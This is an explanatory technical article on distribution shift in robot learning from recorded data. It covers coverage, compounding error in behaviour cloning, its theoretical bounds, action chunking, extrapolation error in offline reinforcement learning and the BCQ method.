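# Distribution shift when robots learn from recorded experience

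## What does it mean for recorded robot data to cover the wrong states?

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a robot's controller learned from and the situations the robot meets when it runs. The problem is an old one in statistics, but it takes a particular form in robotics because many robots now learn from recordings of a person steering an arm, a hand-written script running, or an earlier version of the same controller. The people who made those recordings rarely anticipated every later use. The cups may be on the left of the table in the recordings but on the right in the new job, or the new job may involve a heavier arm or a different camera angle. The robot can then fail badly even though its training went well by every measure the engineers took.

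Coverage is the extent to which the recordings contain the states and actions that the target task requires. Thousands of hours of recordings can still have poor coverage if they include almost no data from the few square centimetres where the robot must do the new task.

### States, actions and policies

*Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) formally defines the standard terms, which come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards. A state, s, is everything that matters about the robot and its surroundings at one moment, such as joint angles and object positions. An action, a, is what the robot does next, such as a small movement of each joint. The world then moves to a new state, s′, with a probability T(s′|s, a) that depends on the physics, and a reward function scores the step with a number. A policy,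 π(a|s), is the rule, usually a neural network, that picks an action based on the current state or camera image. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions from one run of a policy. The aim is to find the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards.

The probability of any one trajectory is a product:

p(s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …) = d₀(s₀) × π(a₀|s₀) × T(s₁|s₀, a₀) × π(a₁|s₁) × T(s₂|s₁, a₁) × …

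Here d₀ gives the probability of each starting state. Averaging over all trajectories and time steps gives the policy's state distribution, dπ(s), which is how often each state occurs when that policy runs. Retraining the robot changes π but not d₀ or T. Because π enters the product at every step, the state distribution changes too.

A small change to a policy can cause a much larger change in the states a robot visits. Suppose an arm starts at the centre of a table, and the person who recorded the log sent it to the right in one run out of 100. A new policy that always goes right at this point, but is otherwise the same, spends the rest of every run in states that 99% of the recordings never reached. If a second decision follows with the same odds, only one recorded run in 10,000 matches the new policy. An image classifier doesn't have this problem, because its label for one photograph doesn't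 affect which photograph comes next.

### Where the recordings come from

Most robot demonstrations come from teleoperation, in which a person drives the robot with a set of controls while a computer records the joint readings, camera images and commands. According to *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026), the main advantage is that the data closely match what the robot can physically do, because the robot produced them. But every hour of data requires a machine and a person. The controls are also clumsy and often give no sense of touch, and as Potter understands it, only a fraction of the recordings ends up useful for training.

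Scripts and learned policies can record robot data without a human operator. *Physical AI*, a survey by Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), describes a grasping project called QT-Opt in which seven arms made over 580,000 grasp attempts in roughly 800 robot-hours. A script chose the grasps at first, and learned policies took over once success reached 50%. Researchers call whatever produced the recordings the behaviour policy, whether it was a person, a script or a network, and a log like QT-Opt's has several. In AutoRT, another collection system in the survey, teleoperators succeeded on 82% of attempts, scripts on 21% and the learned model RT-2 on fewer than 5%. The share of attempts from each source therefore determines how much of the log shows success rather than failure.

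A log can also be left over from earlier training. Lin (1992), in *Self-Improving Reactive Agents Based On Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching*, introduced the reuse of such logs, calling it experience replay. Basic learning programs of the time used each experience once and discarded it. Lin thought this wasteful, since some experiences are rare and others, such as those that involve damage, are costly to obtain. Lin's program stored each experience as a record of four items (state, action, next state, reward) and presented the records to the learning algorithm repeatedly. The store is now called a replay buffer.

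Lin cautioned that replay is useful only if the laws of the environment stay the same or change slowly, which is still true. Otherwise, old experiences become irrelevant or even harmful. In Lin's simulated world of food, obstacles and enemies, replay could also do harm when the current policy would hardly ever choose the stored action. Under one common learning method, a look-up table with a separate entry for every state and action can learn from such records without harm, but a neural network cannot be relied on to do so, because adjusting its estimate for one state also shifts its estimates for others. Lin therefore skipped records whose action had too low a probability under the current policy.

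Teams accept these risks because new recordings are slow to make. *DROID* (2024) introduced an open collection of robot-arm recordings from 564 scenes. *The Matrix* (2024), a project on generating video worlds, reports that 50 collectors took 12 months to produce DROID's 350 hours of interaction, or seven hours per person. The *Matrix* team reused the collection for a purpose far from robot control and kept only the less complex scenes, so its coverage depended on that selection as well as on what the collectors had chosen to record. Larger sets now exist. *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* (2026) puts AgiBot World at about 3,000 hours and its own release at more than 3,500. But Potter points out that robotics still has no equivalent of the huge amount of text used to train language models.

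Some recent releases include failures on purpose. In September 2026, the robot maker AGIBOT (2026) published 11,430 trajectories, including 1,024 successful and 1,369 failed autonomous attempts. One stated aim was to lower data collection costs for other teams. Levine and colleagues describe a more ambitious kind of reuse, in which a cooking robot learns to make a soup with onions and carrots from old recordings of two other soups, one with onions and meat and one with carrots and cucumbers.

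### Two ways to learn from a fixed log

Behaviour cloning trains a network to predict the demonstrator's action from a recorded state or image. The method uses no rewards, so it cannot tell a good action from a poor one. The Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team (2026), in *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality*, added needless detours to demonstrations and found that the resulting policies kept about 90% of the extra path length. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, note that a cloned policy is at best as good as its demonstrations. It can also be much worse, because small mistakes lead to unfamiliar states where the policy makes larger mistakes, a process known as compounding error.

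Offline reinforcement learning aims to beat the behaviour policy. The learner uses a fixed log that includes rewards to look for the policy that would collect the most reward, without any new interaction. Many methods use a value function, Q(s, a), which estimates the total future reward after taking action a in state s. A better policy has to act differently from the recorded one somewhere, so the learner must estimate what would have happened if, for example, the arm had gone left. Levine and colleagues call these "what if" questions. If the log has no such action, the estimate may be badly wrong, which is called extrapolation error. The advantage of this approach is that it can also learn from failures. Amin and colleagues trained a value function on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations to predict how many steps remained before success, and used it to mark which recorded actions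 had helped. They then added the robot's own attempts and human corrections. Those later rounds are not strictly offline, because the robot gathers new data between them.

### What can fail to match

The most familiar mismatch is in the states the robot visits. *DROID* considers whether a dataset always shows tasks in the same small part of the workspace, for example at one table height. Its collectors moved the robot freely between sessions, and the recorded interactions cover a wider range of positions than those in earlier datasets. Statisticians call this kind of mismatch covariate shift, meaning that the inputs change but the right answer for each input stays the same. More recordings from the missing states would therefore help.

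A log can also contain the right states but lack some useful actions. This prevents a robot from learning a task only if the task cannot be done without those actions. In *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Jeen (2024) deleted every "left" action from a simulated dataset, then tested whether policies learned from it could reach two different goals. A standard method overestimated the value of the missing actions and reached neither goal. A more cautious variant reached both, so the log still held enough information for the task.

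*A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) uses separate formulas for a robot's physics and its sensors. The next state is f(x, u, w), where x is the current state, u the control input and w a disturbance. The measurement is h(x, v), where v is sensor noise. Making the arm heavier changes f, while moving the camera changes h but not how the arm responds to control inputs.

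For the physics, Jeen trained simulated robots with their mass and damping at half and one and a half times the usual values, then tested them at the usual values (interpolation between the training conditions) and at double (extrapolation beyond them). Changed physics is a more awkward problem than changed states because a robot may now learn the wrong answer from old recordings. For example, a push that once moved a box ten centimetres may now move it five.

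A sensor fault can make a policy fail just as badly, even when the robot's mechanics are intact. The Maniformer team ran a policy on a robot whose joint sensors had the wrong zero point, so the same readings corresponded to different joint positions than in training, and all 30 trials failed. The team also studied a subtler fault, in which the demonstrator saw something that the robot's cameras did not. Operators standing in the room could see a block outside the camera's initial view and reached for it with the nearer arm. Policies trained on those recordings picked the correct arm 50% of the time, which is chance. When the operators instead made the robot lean over and look before choosing an arm, the figure rose to 100%. More recordings of the first kind would not have helped, because they did not include what the operators saw when they chose an arm.

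Finally, the task may differ from the recorded one. A recording of someone putting cups into a cupboard contains the wrong actions for a robot that has to take them out, and a cloned policy will copy them. Offline reinforcement learning can in principle make better use of the same log, because the recorded steps still show what happens when the arm moves in a certain way, and only the rewards need replacing. In practice, a robot doing a new task also tends to reach states that the log doesn't cover. Changing the robot can alter the physics, sensors and available actions together.

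### Thin coverage and no coverage

Picture a table with ten zones and a log of 1,000 steps. The new task spends half its time in zone 7, where the log has 5 steps. Zone 7 thus makes up 0.5% of the data and 50% of the job, a ratio of 100. (The largest such ratio over all states and actions is called concentrability.)

An ordinary test on held-out data would barely reveal the problem. If a policy errs on 1% of steps in the other nine zones and 60% of steps in zone 7, its error rate on data with the log's proportions is 0.995 × 1% + 0.005 × 60%, or about 1.3%. On the new task, its error rate is 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 60%, or 30.5%. This doesn't account for any mistakes that carry the robot into worse states.

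Doubling the log to 2,000 steps in the same pattern adds only 5 steps in zone 7, where the team needs more data, and brings the total there to 10. If the error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, as it does for independent measurements, going from 5 to 10 cuts the error in zone 7 by about 30%. To have 500 steps there, the team would need to add 99,000 steps of the old kind to the original log, or 495 steps recorded in zone 7.

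Real datasets show a somewhat similar pattern. Gao and colleagues cite evidence that generalisation improves roughly as a power law with the variety of environments and objects, while more demonstrations in the same setting bring diminishing returns. In QT-Opt, training on another 28,000 grasps the policy itself had made, less than 5% of the size of the original log, raised success on unseen objects from 87% to 96%. The figures alone don't show how much of that gain came from better-matched data and how much from extra training.

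Five steps in zone 7 is thin coverage. If the log had no steps there, doubling it in the same pattern would add no data about the zone. Levine and colleagues observe that if a dataset never shows the regions where the reward is high, it may be impossible to discover them. With thin coverage, the learner has some evidence, but it may be misleading, and replaying the 5 steps a thousand times adds no new evidence. Lin gives the example of an action that brings a heavy penalty 80% of the time. A learner that has just seen it go unpunished, and replays that one experience repeatedly, will conclude that the action is harmless.

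The count of 5 also depends on where someone drew the zone boundaries. If zones 6 and 8 look much like zone 7 and call for the same movements, a network may apply what it learned in those zones to zone 7, and 5 steps could be plenty. But the 5 steps could also be consecutive moments from a single pass of the arm on its way somewhere else. The log would then contain the state "gripper above zone 7" but no example of picking anything up there.

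## Why does a robot that copies demonstrations drift away from them?

A cloned policy can predict the demonstrator's actions accurately on recorded images and still fail once it controls the machine. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University ran into this problem around 1990 while teaching a van to steer.

### A van that stayed in the middle of the road

Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), a small neural network that steered a modified Chevrolet van. A 30-by-32-pixel camera image fed five hidden units, which fed 30 output units representing steering directions from sharp left to sharp right. The network learned to match a person's steering as they drove at about 4 miles per hour for roughly five minutes. It could then drive similar roads at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's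 top speed.

A competent driver keeps to the middle of the road, so the camera recorded almost no views from a van that had strayed towards the edge, and no examples of how to steer back. A network driving by itself will stray occasionally, and Pomerleau saw that it would not have learned how to recover.

Pomerleau used software to create the missing images. It shifted each camera image seven times to the left and seven times to the right, in steps of 0.25 metres, to imitate the view from a displaced van. It also changed the steering direction for each shifted image to the one that would bring the van back to the point the driver had been aiming for. *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes another version in which the software also rotated the images by up to 6 degrees.

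This worked because the camera's height above the ground was known and simple geometry gave the right correction. No equally simple rule gives the correction for a gripper that has half knocked over a cup. The shifted images also left gaps. When the network trained on a poorly defined dirt road with a ditch on its right, every shifted copy of the images still had the ditch on the right. The network learned to steer mainly by the ditch, and it swerved from side to side when the van drove the other way.

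### How one mistake leads to the next

*An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) explains this drift using a driving game with two choices, left and right. At some point the policy steers differently from the human driver. The car is now slightly off centre, and the next image looks unlike most of the training images. The policy is more likely to make a mistake on an unfamiliar image, and a second mistake takes the car closer to the edge of the road, where there is even less training data. The car often ends up off the road.

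Bagnell also considers more ordinary explanations for this failure. In experiments with a racing game, a simple linear model predicted the driver's steering well enough, so it wasn't too weak. Its errors on held-out data were close to its training errors, so it hadn't merely memorised the examples. Yet the car failed three or four times per lap on average, and it kept failing several times per lap however much demonstration data was added. DAgger, a method in which the teacher labels the states that the policy itself reaches, brought failures close to zero with the same number of examples.

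### A bound that grows with the square of the task

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Let T be the number of steps in the task, also known as its horizon. Let ε be the share of steps on which the cloned policy would choose a different action from the demonstrator, whom the theory calls the expert, averaged over the states in the expert's own runs. Each step costs between 0 and 1, and J is the expected total cost of a run. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the result in this form, where π* is the expert's policy:

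J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

This bound has a short proof when the expert always acts the same way in the same state. Until the cloned policy makes its first mistake, it visits the same states the expert would, so the error rate from the demonstrations applies. After that, ε doesn't constrain the policy's behavior, so we assume the worst, a cost of 1 on every remaining step. The chance of at least one mistake by a given step is no more than the sum of the chances on all the steps so far (the union bound), which is at most Tε. Each of the T steps therefore adds an expected cost of at most Tε, so the total is at most T²ε.

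That bound covers the case where all the mistakes come at the start. If they are spread evenly across the run, the chance of a mistake by step t is at most tε, so the total is at most ε(1 + 2 + … + T), or εT(T + 1)/2.

Suppose a policy is 99% accurate on the demonstrations (ε = 0.01), runs for 100 steps (T = 100), and never recovers from its first mistake. The union bound gives 0.01 × 5,050 = 50.5 bad steps, which is an overestimate because it counts runs with several mistakes more than once. If each step carries an independent 1% risk until the first mistake, the chance that the robot has made a mistake by step t is 1 − 0.99ᵗ. Adding this up over 100 steps gives about 37 bad steps, compared with one for a robot that recovers instantly.

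| Steps in the task | Bad steps with instant recovery | Bad steps with no recovery | Union bound with no recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5 | 10.9 | 12.75 |
| 100 | 1 | 37.2 | 50.5 |
| 200 | 2 | 114.3 | 201 |

Doubling the task from 100 steps to 200 roughly triples the number of bad steps. (The union bound for 200 steps exceeds 200, so it is no longer informative.) Improving accuracy to ε = 0.001 reduces the number of bad steps in the 100-step task from 37 to about 5.

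Most real tasks allow some recovery. Ross and colleagues prove a second bound, uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately after it. When a van drifts ten centimetres, it can steer back within a few steps, so u is small. But an arm that drops an egg cannot undo the mistake, so u may be as large as the cost of failing the rest of the task. Bagnell therefore suggests reading T as the time over which a mistake can still matter, which may be much shorter than the whole run.

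In the second bound, however, ε is the error rate on the states that the cloned policy visits, which a log of expert runs does not measure. A low error rate on the demonstrations is therefore not enough to obtain the better bound, even when recovery is easy for the expert, because the policy must also be able to recover.

### When the length of the task stops mattering

The quadratic bound takes ε as given. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) instead ask how many demonstrations a learner needs, and reach a much more encouraging answer. They analyse training with the log loss, which is log(1/π(a|s)) for each recorded action. The loss is large when the policy gave a low probability to the expert's action. Its sum over a run is the negative log of the probability that the policy would choose all of the recorded actions. The physics contributes the same factors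 to a trajectory's probability under every policy, so minimising the log loss amounts to fitting whole trajectories.

For an expert who always acts the same way in the same state, the learned policy's expected reward falls short of the expert's by at most

8R × log(2|Π|/δ) / n

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here R is the most reward a run can bring, |Π| is the number of candidate policies and n is the number of demonstrations. T does not appear. Suppose a run earns 1 for success and 0 for failure, and that there are a million candidate policies and 1,000 demonstrations. With δ = 0.05, the success rate is then at most 14 percentage points below the expert's, whether the task takes 50 steps or 5,000. If every step carries its own reward, R grows with T, so the shortfall can grow in proportion to T, but not to its square.

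The proof counts runs rather than steps. The share of runs in which the policy and the expert would disagree at least once is the same on the robot's runs as on the expert's, because the two visit the same states until they first disagree. Each demonstration tests whether a candidate policy agrees with the expert for a whole run, and with n demonstrations the share of runs containing a disagreement shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, however long the runs are.

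This is compatible with the quadratic bound. In the earlier example, an error rate of 1% over 100 steps means 63% of runs contain a mistake. Such a policy is poor under both analyses. Foster and colleagues add that increasing the number of complete demonstrations reduces that percentage at a rate that doesn't depend on the length of the task.

This result holds only if the candidates include the expert's policy and the same network is used at every step, as it is in nearly all practical systems. With a separate policy for each step, the number of candidates grows with the horizon and the extra factor of T comes back. An expert who sometimes acts differently in the same state is also harder to copy, which matters for robots because human operators rarely do a task the same way twice. With such an expert, the guaranteed error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, and if every step carries a reward,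 the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of the horizon in the worst case.

The requirement that the candidates include the expert's policy is also hard to meet. In *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification*, Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) study learners that cannot reproduce the expert everywhere, for example because a robot and a person have different senses or bodies. They argue that such a learner has to interact with its environment, since it must make some mistakes. The Maniformer experiment had a mismatch in senses, because the operators could see a block that the robot's cameras could not.

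Foster and colleagues tested their prediction on tasks they could lengthen without making them harder. A simulated two-legged robot called Walker2d copied an expert trained by reinforcement learning, over horizons from 50 to 500 steps. With rewards rescaled to a fixed total, the gap between the copy and the expert hardly changed as the horizon grew. The gap shrank slightly in the Atari game Beamrider, but it grew in a task that involved closing brackets in the right order, where longer sequences also require a more complex expert. The choice of loss may not have mattered much for the walking robot, since squared error did about as well as the log loss.

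### When small errors grow exponentially

*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) reaches the far more pessimistic conclusion that a cloned policy's mistakes need not die out, even in a strongly stable system. The paper studies systems whose states and actions are real numbers, such as positions and forces. The effect of a small push on these systems shrinks by at least a constant factor per step, apart from a fixed initial multiple, both when nobody is controlling them and when the expert is.

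In some systems, a robot that closely matches its demonstrations still makes errors that provably grow exponentially as it runs, if its learned policy is "simple". A simple policy chooses its action using only the current state, its average action varies smoothly with the state, and any random noise it adds is the same in every state. The robot can bring its error on the demonstrations down to about ε, but its error when it runs for T steps is at least a constant times 1.05ᵀ × ε, up to a ceiling that depends on how sharply the policy's response can vary. The factor 1.05ᵀ is about 130 after 100 steps and about 17,000 after 200. The 1.05 comes from the mathematical construction, not from measuring a robot. The result applies to every method that learns a simple policy from expert recordings alone, including offline reinforcement learning.

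The proof uses two systems that produce identical demonstrations. Each system's state has two coordinates, p and q. Where the demonstrations could distinguish the two systems, p is always zero, so the recordings show how to respond to q but not to p. Both experts respond to q in the same way. A learner that copies this response still has to choose a number, a, for how strongly its action depends on p.

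With the settings from the paper's simulation, each step multiplies any displacement in p by 1.125 + a in the first system and by a − 0.969 in the second. The displacement shrinks only if the multiplier is between −1 and 1. That range is 2 wide, but the two multipliers are always about 2.09 apart, so no value of a works for both systems. The first expert uses a = −1.125, which removes a displacement in one step. In the second system, the same value would more than double the displacement at every step.

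Even a controller that did nothing would be safe in both systems. In the first, q's influence on p helps keep p under control, but the expert's response to q cancels that influence. This is safe for the expert because it also corrects p directly. The learner copies the expert's response to q, so it cancels the helpful influence too, but it has to guess how the expert corrects p.

The initial displacement comes from an ordinary learning error. Half of the runs start in a separate region, where the expert's action follows an unknown curve that the learner can only approximate from a finite set of demonstrations. The expert's first action brings p exactly to zero, while the learner's leaves it slightly off. ALVINN had much the same problem, because a driver who stays in the middle of the road never shows how to return to it.

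An engineer who knew the system's physics could avoid this problem by considering only controllers that stabilise the system. The problem is worse if the system is unstable without control. Simchowitz and colleagues show that the error of any policy learned from expert recordings alone can then grow as 2ᵀ until it reaches a ceiling, even if the policy uses memory or carefully chosen randomness.

### Why the two results do not conflict

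The guarantee from Foster and colleagues depends on matching the expert's actions exactly. This is feasible when the choice is between left and right, but if the expert turns a joint by 12.3714 degrees, a learner will almost always be slightly off. Simchowitz and colleagues illustrate this with learning a curve of limited steepness from n exact samples. A learner can get within about 1/n of the right value, but in the worst case its chance of matching it exactly is zero.

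If agreement must be exact, every run contains a disagreement no matter how many demonstrations there are, and the guarantee does not rule out the policy losing all of the available reward. The quadratic bound also becomes useless, because ε is 1. Rounding actions to a grid would make exact matches possible again, but the rounding errors can compound. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) also describes the discrete setting as a poor fit for continuous control.

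Walker2d also has continuous actions, yet its copies did not get worse with longer horizons. That is consistent with the exponential result, which proves only that errors can grow exponentially in some systems. The outcome depends on whether small deviations shrink or grow while the learned policy is in control. If they shrink, Simchowitz and colleagues prove that the error during a run is at most a constant multiple of the error on the demonstrations. Expert recordings alone may not show which case applies.

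Their simulation shows that held-out error can be a misleading guide to drift. They trained policies on 8,192 demonstrations from a four-dimensional version of the first system, then ran them for up to 32 steps and measured the largest displacement in the direction that the expert keeps at zero. As training went on, plain behaviour cloning got better at predicting held-out expert actions but drifted further when it ran. Random actions caused larger errors at first but ended up drifting less than every learned policy, because the system's own stability kept those errors from building up. The system was designed to make imitation fail, so this ranking shouldn't be taken as a prediction for real robot arms.

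Foster and colleagues saw a milder version of the problem in Walker2d. Held-out log loss tracked reward closely, but some policies trained with squared error earned quite different rewards despite having nearly the same held-out loss.

### Action chunking and diffusion policies

A policy that breaks any of the conditions for being "simple" may not be subject to the exponential bound. One common way to do this in robot learning is action chunking, in which the policy predicts several actions at once and the robot carries them all out before the policy runs again. In the simulation, error did not grow exponentially for policies with chunks of four or eight actions. Simchowitz and colleagues attribute this to the stability of the underlying system, which damps errors while the policy is not reacting to them.

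Many researchers have assumed that action chunking helps because the policy makes fewer decisions. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) tests this idea using delayed policies, which predict the current action from an earlier state but still make a new decision at every step. The delayed policies performed about as well as chunked ones, so making fewer decisions can't be the whole reason chunking helps.

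According to the same study, chunking reduces the compounding of errors but doesn't eliminate it. In smooth systems with no guarantee of stability, errors from ordinary cloning can grow as 2ᵀ over T steps, while the worst-case growth with chunks of k actions is (k + 1)^(T/k). Over 32 steps, leaving out constants, that is a factor of about 4.3 billion for ordinary cloning and 6,600 for chunks of eight. Delayed policies achieve the same reduction.

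Chunking thus has its strongest theoretical support where the system is stable without feedback. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) describes a test for this stability at individual states. The test changes the first action by about the trained policy's typical error, replays the remaining actions unchanged, and tracks whether the deviation grows or shrinks. If it grows, a longer chunk gives the error more time to build up before the policy can respond.

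Diffusion policies can also reduce drift. They generate an action by starting from random noise and refining it in stages, so the spread of possible actions can depend on the state. Researchers usually justify them on the grounds that people may do a task in several ways, and averaging those ways can produce an action nobody would take. In the simulation, a diffusion policy drifted less than plain behaviour cloning even though the expert had only one way of acting. Adding chunking improved it further.

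A simplified example from Simchowitz and colleagues suggests why randomness might help. Suppose each step multiplies a displacement by either 1.1 or −1.1, and the policy has no information about which. At each step, it picks one of the two cases at random and applies the correction for that case. Half the time this removes the displacement, which then stays at zero. Otherwise the displacement grows by a factor of 2.2. After ten steps, there is about a 1 in 1,000 chance that any displacement remains, but if it does, it is about 2,700 times its original size. The average penalty stays modest because the theory limits the penalty for any one step, but a displacement that large could still damage a real robot arm.

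It isn't clear that trained diffusion policies work this way. Simchowitz and colleagues call their evidence preliminary, and they also prove that errors still compound for a broad class of random policies, though possibly much less. Memory might be safer in this example. A policy that stores its last action and the result can determine the sign of the multiplier after one step and then cancel the displacement.

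### Demonstrations that cover small mistakes

The remaining way to avoid exponential error is to change the data. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that plain behaviour cloning avoids it if the expert's states are sufficiently spread out at each step after the first and the expert's control damps small disturbances, even if the system is unstable without control. The error during a run is then at most proportional to the horizon, with constants that depend on the system, plus a small term for states near the edge of the region the data covers.

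Spread in the recorded states helps because low average error on the recordings then implies low error close to most of those states. A robot that drifts slightly is still in a state where its policy is accurate, so it corrects disturbances as the expert does. In the two-system example, recordings with some displacement in p would have shown the learner which correction to use.

Adding random noise to the expert's actions during recording can produce a spread of states around the expert's usual path, provided the noise can push the system in every direction that matters. Pomerleau's shifted road images had a similar purpose, although software generated them and the van had not actually strayed. The states added by both methods lie close to the expert's usual path, so they can teach a robot to correct a small slip, but a robot that has gone well beyond them still lacks examples.

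## Why do value estimates fail on actions the recordings lack, and how far does caution help?

Offline reinforcement learning has to compare recorded actions with untried ones, and mistakes in that comparison can ruin a policy during training, before the robot runs it.

### Where the unrecorded action enters

Most methods that learn a value function train it on the log's records with the Bellman update:

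Q(s, a) ← r + γ × max Q(s′, a′), taking the maximum over all actions a′

Here r is the recorded reward, and γ is the discount factor, a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The update sets the value of an action to the reward it brought plus the discounted value of the best action available next. The log supplies s, a, r and s′, but the maximum is taken over every action a′ the robot could take in s′, and the log may contain only one of them. For the rest, Q(s′, a′) is the network's extrapolation from other records.

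Taking the maximum of these extrapolated values favours those with positive errors, so the errors don't cancel out. Suppose ten unseen actions are each worth exactly 1.0, and the network's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.3. The largest of ten draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 1.54, so the largest estimate averages 1.0 + 0.3 × 1.54, or about 1.46. The update therefore overstates the value of the next state by 0.46 on average. With two unseen actions the overstatement would be 0.17, and with 100 it would be 0.75. A robot arm can choose from a continuous range of movements, but neighbouring movements tend to have similar errors, so they don't count as independent draws.

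The robot has lost nothing so far, because all ten actions are equally good. But if the recordings also contain an action worth 1.2, and the network estimates its value exactly, the robot will still choose one of the ten worse actions whenever any of them has an estimate above 1.2. The chance of that is about 95%.

The error also spreads to earlier states, even for actions the log contains. If a logged action leads to this state without earning a reward, and γ is 0.99, its true value is 0.99, but the update estimates it at about 1.45. Fifty steps before the unseen actions, the overestimate is still about 0.28.

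The overstatement can also accumulate over steps. Suppose every state has ten unseen actions, and the network estimates each one as the value of the recorded action in that state plus a new error of the same size. Each step back adds 0.46 to the discounted overstatement from the step after it. After ten such states the total is about 4.4, for actions that are worth about 1. Its limit is 0.46/(1 − 0.99), or 46. The training loss may stay low because it measures how well the network matches targets that contain the same errors.

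A robot that learns while it acts can correct an overestimate. If it overestimates the value of moving left, it moves left, receives less reward than predicted, and adds a record that lowers the estimate. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, point out that overestimates can be useful here because they encourage exploration. With a fixed log, the policy still prefers the overestimated action, but there are no new records to correct the estimate.

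### Three datasets for a hopping robot

Fujimoto and colleagues attribute extrapolation error to three related causes. The simplest is absent data, where the log has nothing close to the action in question. Another, which they call model bias, arises when outcomes are partly random and the log contains too few of them. If a box slips off the gripper one time in ten, a log of three lifts may contain no slips. The third is training mismatch. The loss weights each record equally, so a network fits common situations well and rare ones poorly, even if the new policy will spend most of its time in the rare ones. Giving more weight to records of the situations the new policy will encounter most helps only if the log contains such records.

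They tested how serious this was on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward without falling. They used DDPG, which trains one network to estimate the value of actions and another to output the action with the highest estimate. In each test, one DDPG agent gathered data by controlling the robot, and another learned from that data without controlling the robot itself.

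The "final buffer" dataset was meant to give wide coverage. It contains every step from the first agent's million steps of training, with a lot of random noise added to the agent's actions. In the "concurrent" test, both agents trained side by side on the same growing log, with less noise. For the "imitation" dataset, a fully trained agent recorded a million steps of expert behaviour.

The offline learner did clearly worse than the data-gathering agent all three times, and its value estimates were unstable or grew without limit. The concurrent result is the most surprising, because the two agents used the same algorithm and the same data. They differed in their starting networks and in which one controlled the robot. On the expert data, the learner soon switched from the expert's actions to others whose value it had overestimated. Plain behaviour cloning, which copies actions without comparing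 their estimated values, did best on that dataset.

### Learning from someone else's mistakes

Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, extended the concurrent test to 57 Atari games and called it tandem learning. An active agent played the game. A passive agent with the same design but different starting weights trained on the same batches of data in the same order as the active agent.

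The passive agents generally failed to learn adequately from data that had been enough for the active ones. After 100 million steps, the passive and active agents preferred different actions in more than 75% of states on average. In about 12 of the 57 games, the passive agent strongly overestimated some values, and the overestimation grew as training continued.

A variant called the forked tandem removes the difference in starting weights. The team trained one agent, copied it, and stopped training the original. The original kept playing, and the copy continued to train on the fresh data from that play. The copy began as a good player learning from its own style of play, yet its performance collapsed in all but the easiest games. A competent policy mostly repeats its preferred actions, so even an unlimited supply of its data contains little about other actions.

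These experiments also show that the Bellman update amplifies the problem but isn't necessary for it. When Ostrovski and colleagues gave the passive network the active network's training targets in place of its own, it stopped overestimating relative to the active network, but the performance gap shrank only slightly. In another forked test, they dropped the Bellman update and trained the copy to predict the total rewards that the frozen agent received. Its predictions for typical recorded actions became accurate, but its play still collapsed. This fits the earlier example, in which choosing the highest of several unreliable estimates gave the robot a 95% chance of picking a worse action before any error had spread to other states.

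The gap shrank substantially when 10% to 20% of the passive agent's training data came from its own play, and disappeared when half did. Having the active agent take more random actions also helped, but extra training on the same data made the passive agent worse. These percentages may not carry over to robot arms, because Atari games have at most 18 actions and no physical wear.

A log can sometimes be varied enough to make up for the lack of interaction. In *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues (2019) note that an earlier study trained ordinary methods on an Atari agent's entire history of 50 million steps and roughly matched online learning. That history came from many successive policies. When Fujimoto and colleagues instead used 10 million steps from a single, partly trained policy, many methods, including some designed for fixed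 logs, did worse than that policy. The two studies differ in both the amount and the variety of data, so comparing them doesn't show how much each contributed.

### BCQ restricts the choice of actions

An obvious precaution is to stop the learner from considering actions that the log lacks. Batch-Constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ), which Fujimoto, Meger and Precup introduced alongside the Hopper tests, trains a generative network G to imitate the recorded actions in each state. The policy then draws n candidate actions from G, adjusts each one slightly, and picks the best:

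π(s) = the action aᵢ + ξ(s, aᵢ) with the highest Q, for a₁, …, aₙ drawn from G(s)

Another network produces the adjustment ξ, which must stay between −Φ and Φ. The Bellman update uses the same restricted set of candidates. BCQ is close to behaviour cloning when it has one candidate and no adjustment, and it approaches ordinary Q-learning, including its errors, as the number of candidates and Φ become large. BCQ also trains two value networks and gives more weight to the lower estimate, which discourages actions that lead to uncertain states.

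Fujimoto and colleagues found that BCQ was the only method they tested that matched or beat the data-gathering policy in every case. They also built a dataset from an expert that acted at random 30% of the time and had noise added to its other actions. BCQ did much better than this noisy demonstrator, while both cloning and ordinary reinforcement learning did poorly. They also proved that BCQ does at least as well as the data-gathering policy from any recorded state, but the proof requires a look-up table instead of a network, actions with perfectly predictable outcomes, and a log made of complete runs.

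For tasks with a short list of actions, the later Atari benchmark uses a simpler rule. It allows an action only if

G(a|s) / (the largest G for any action in s) > τ

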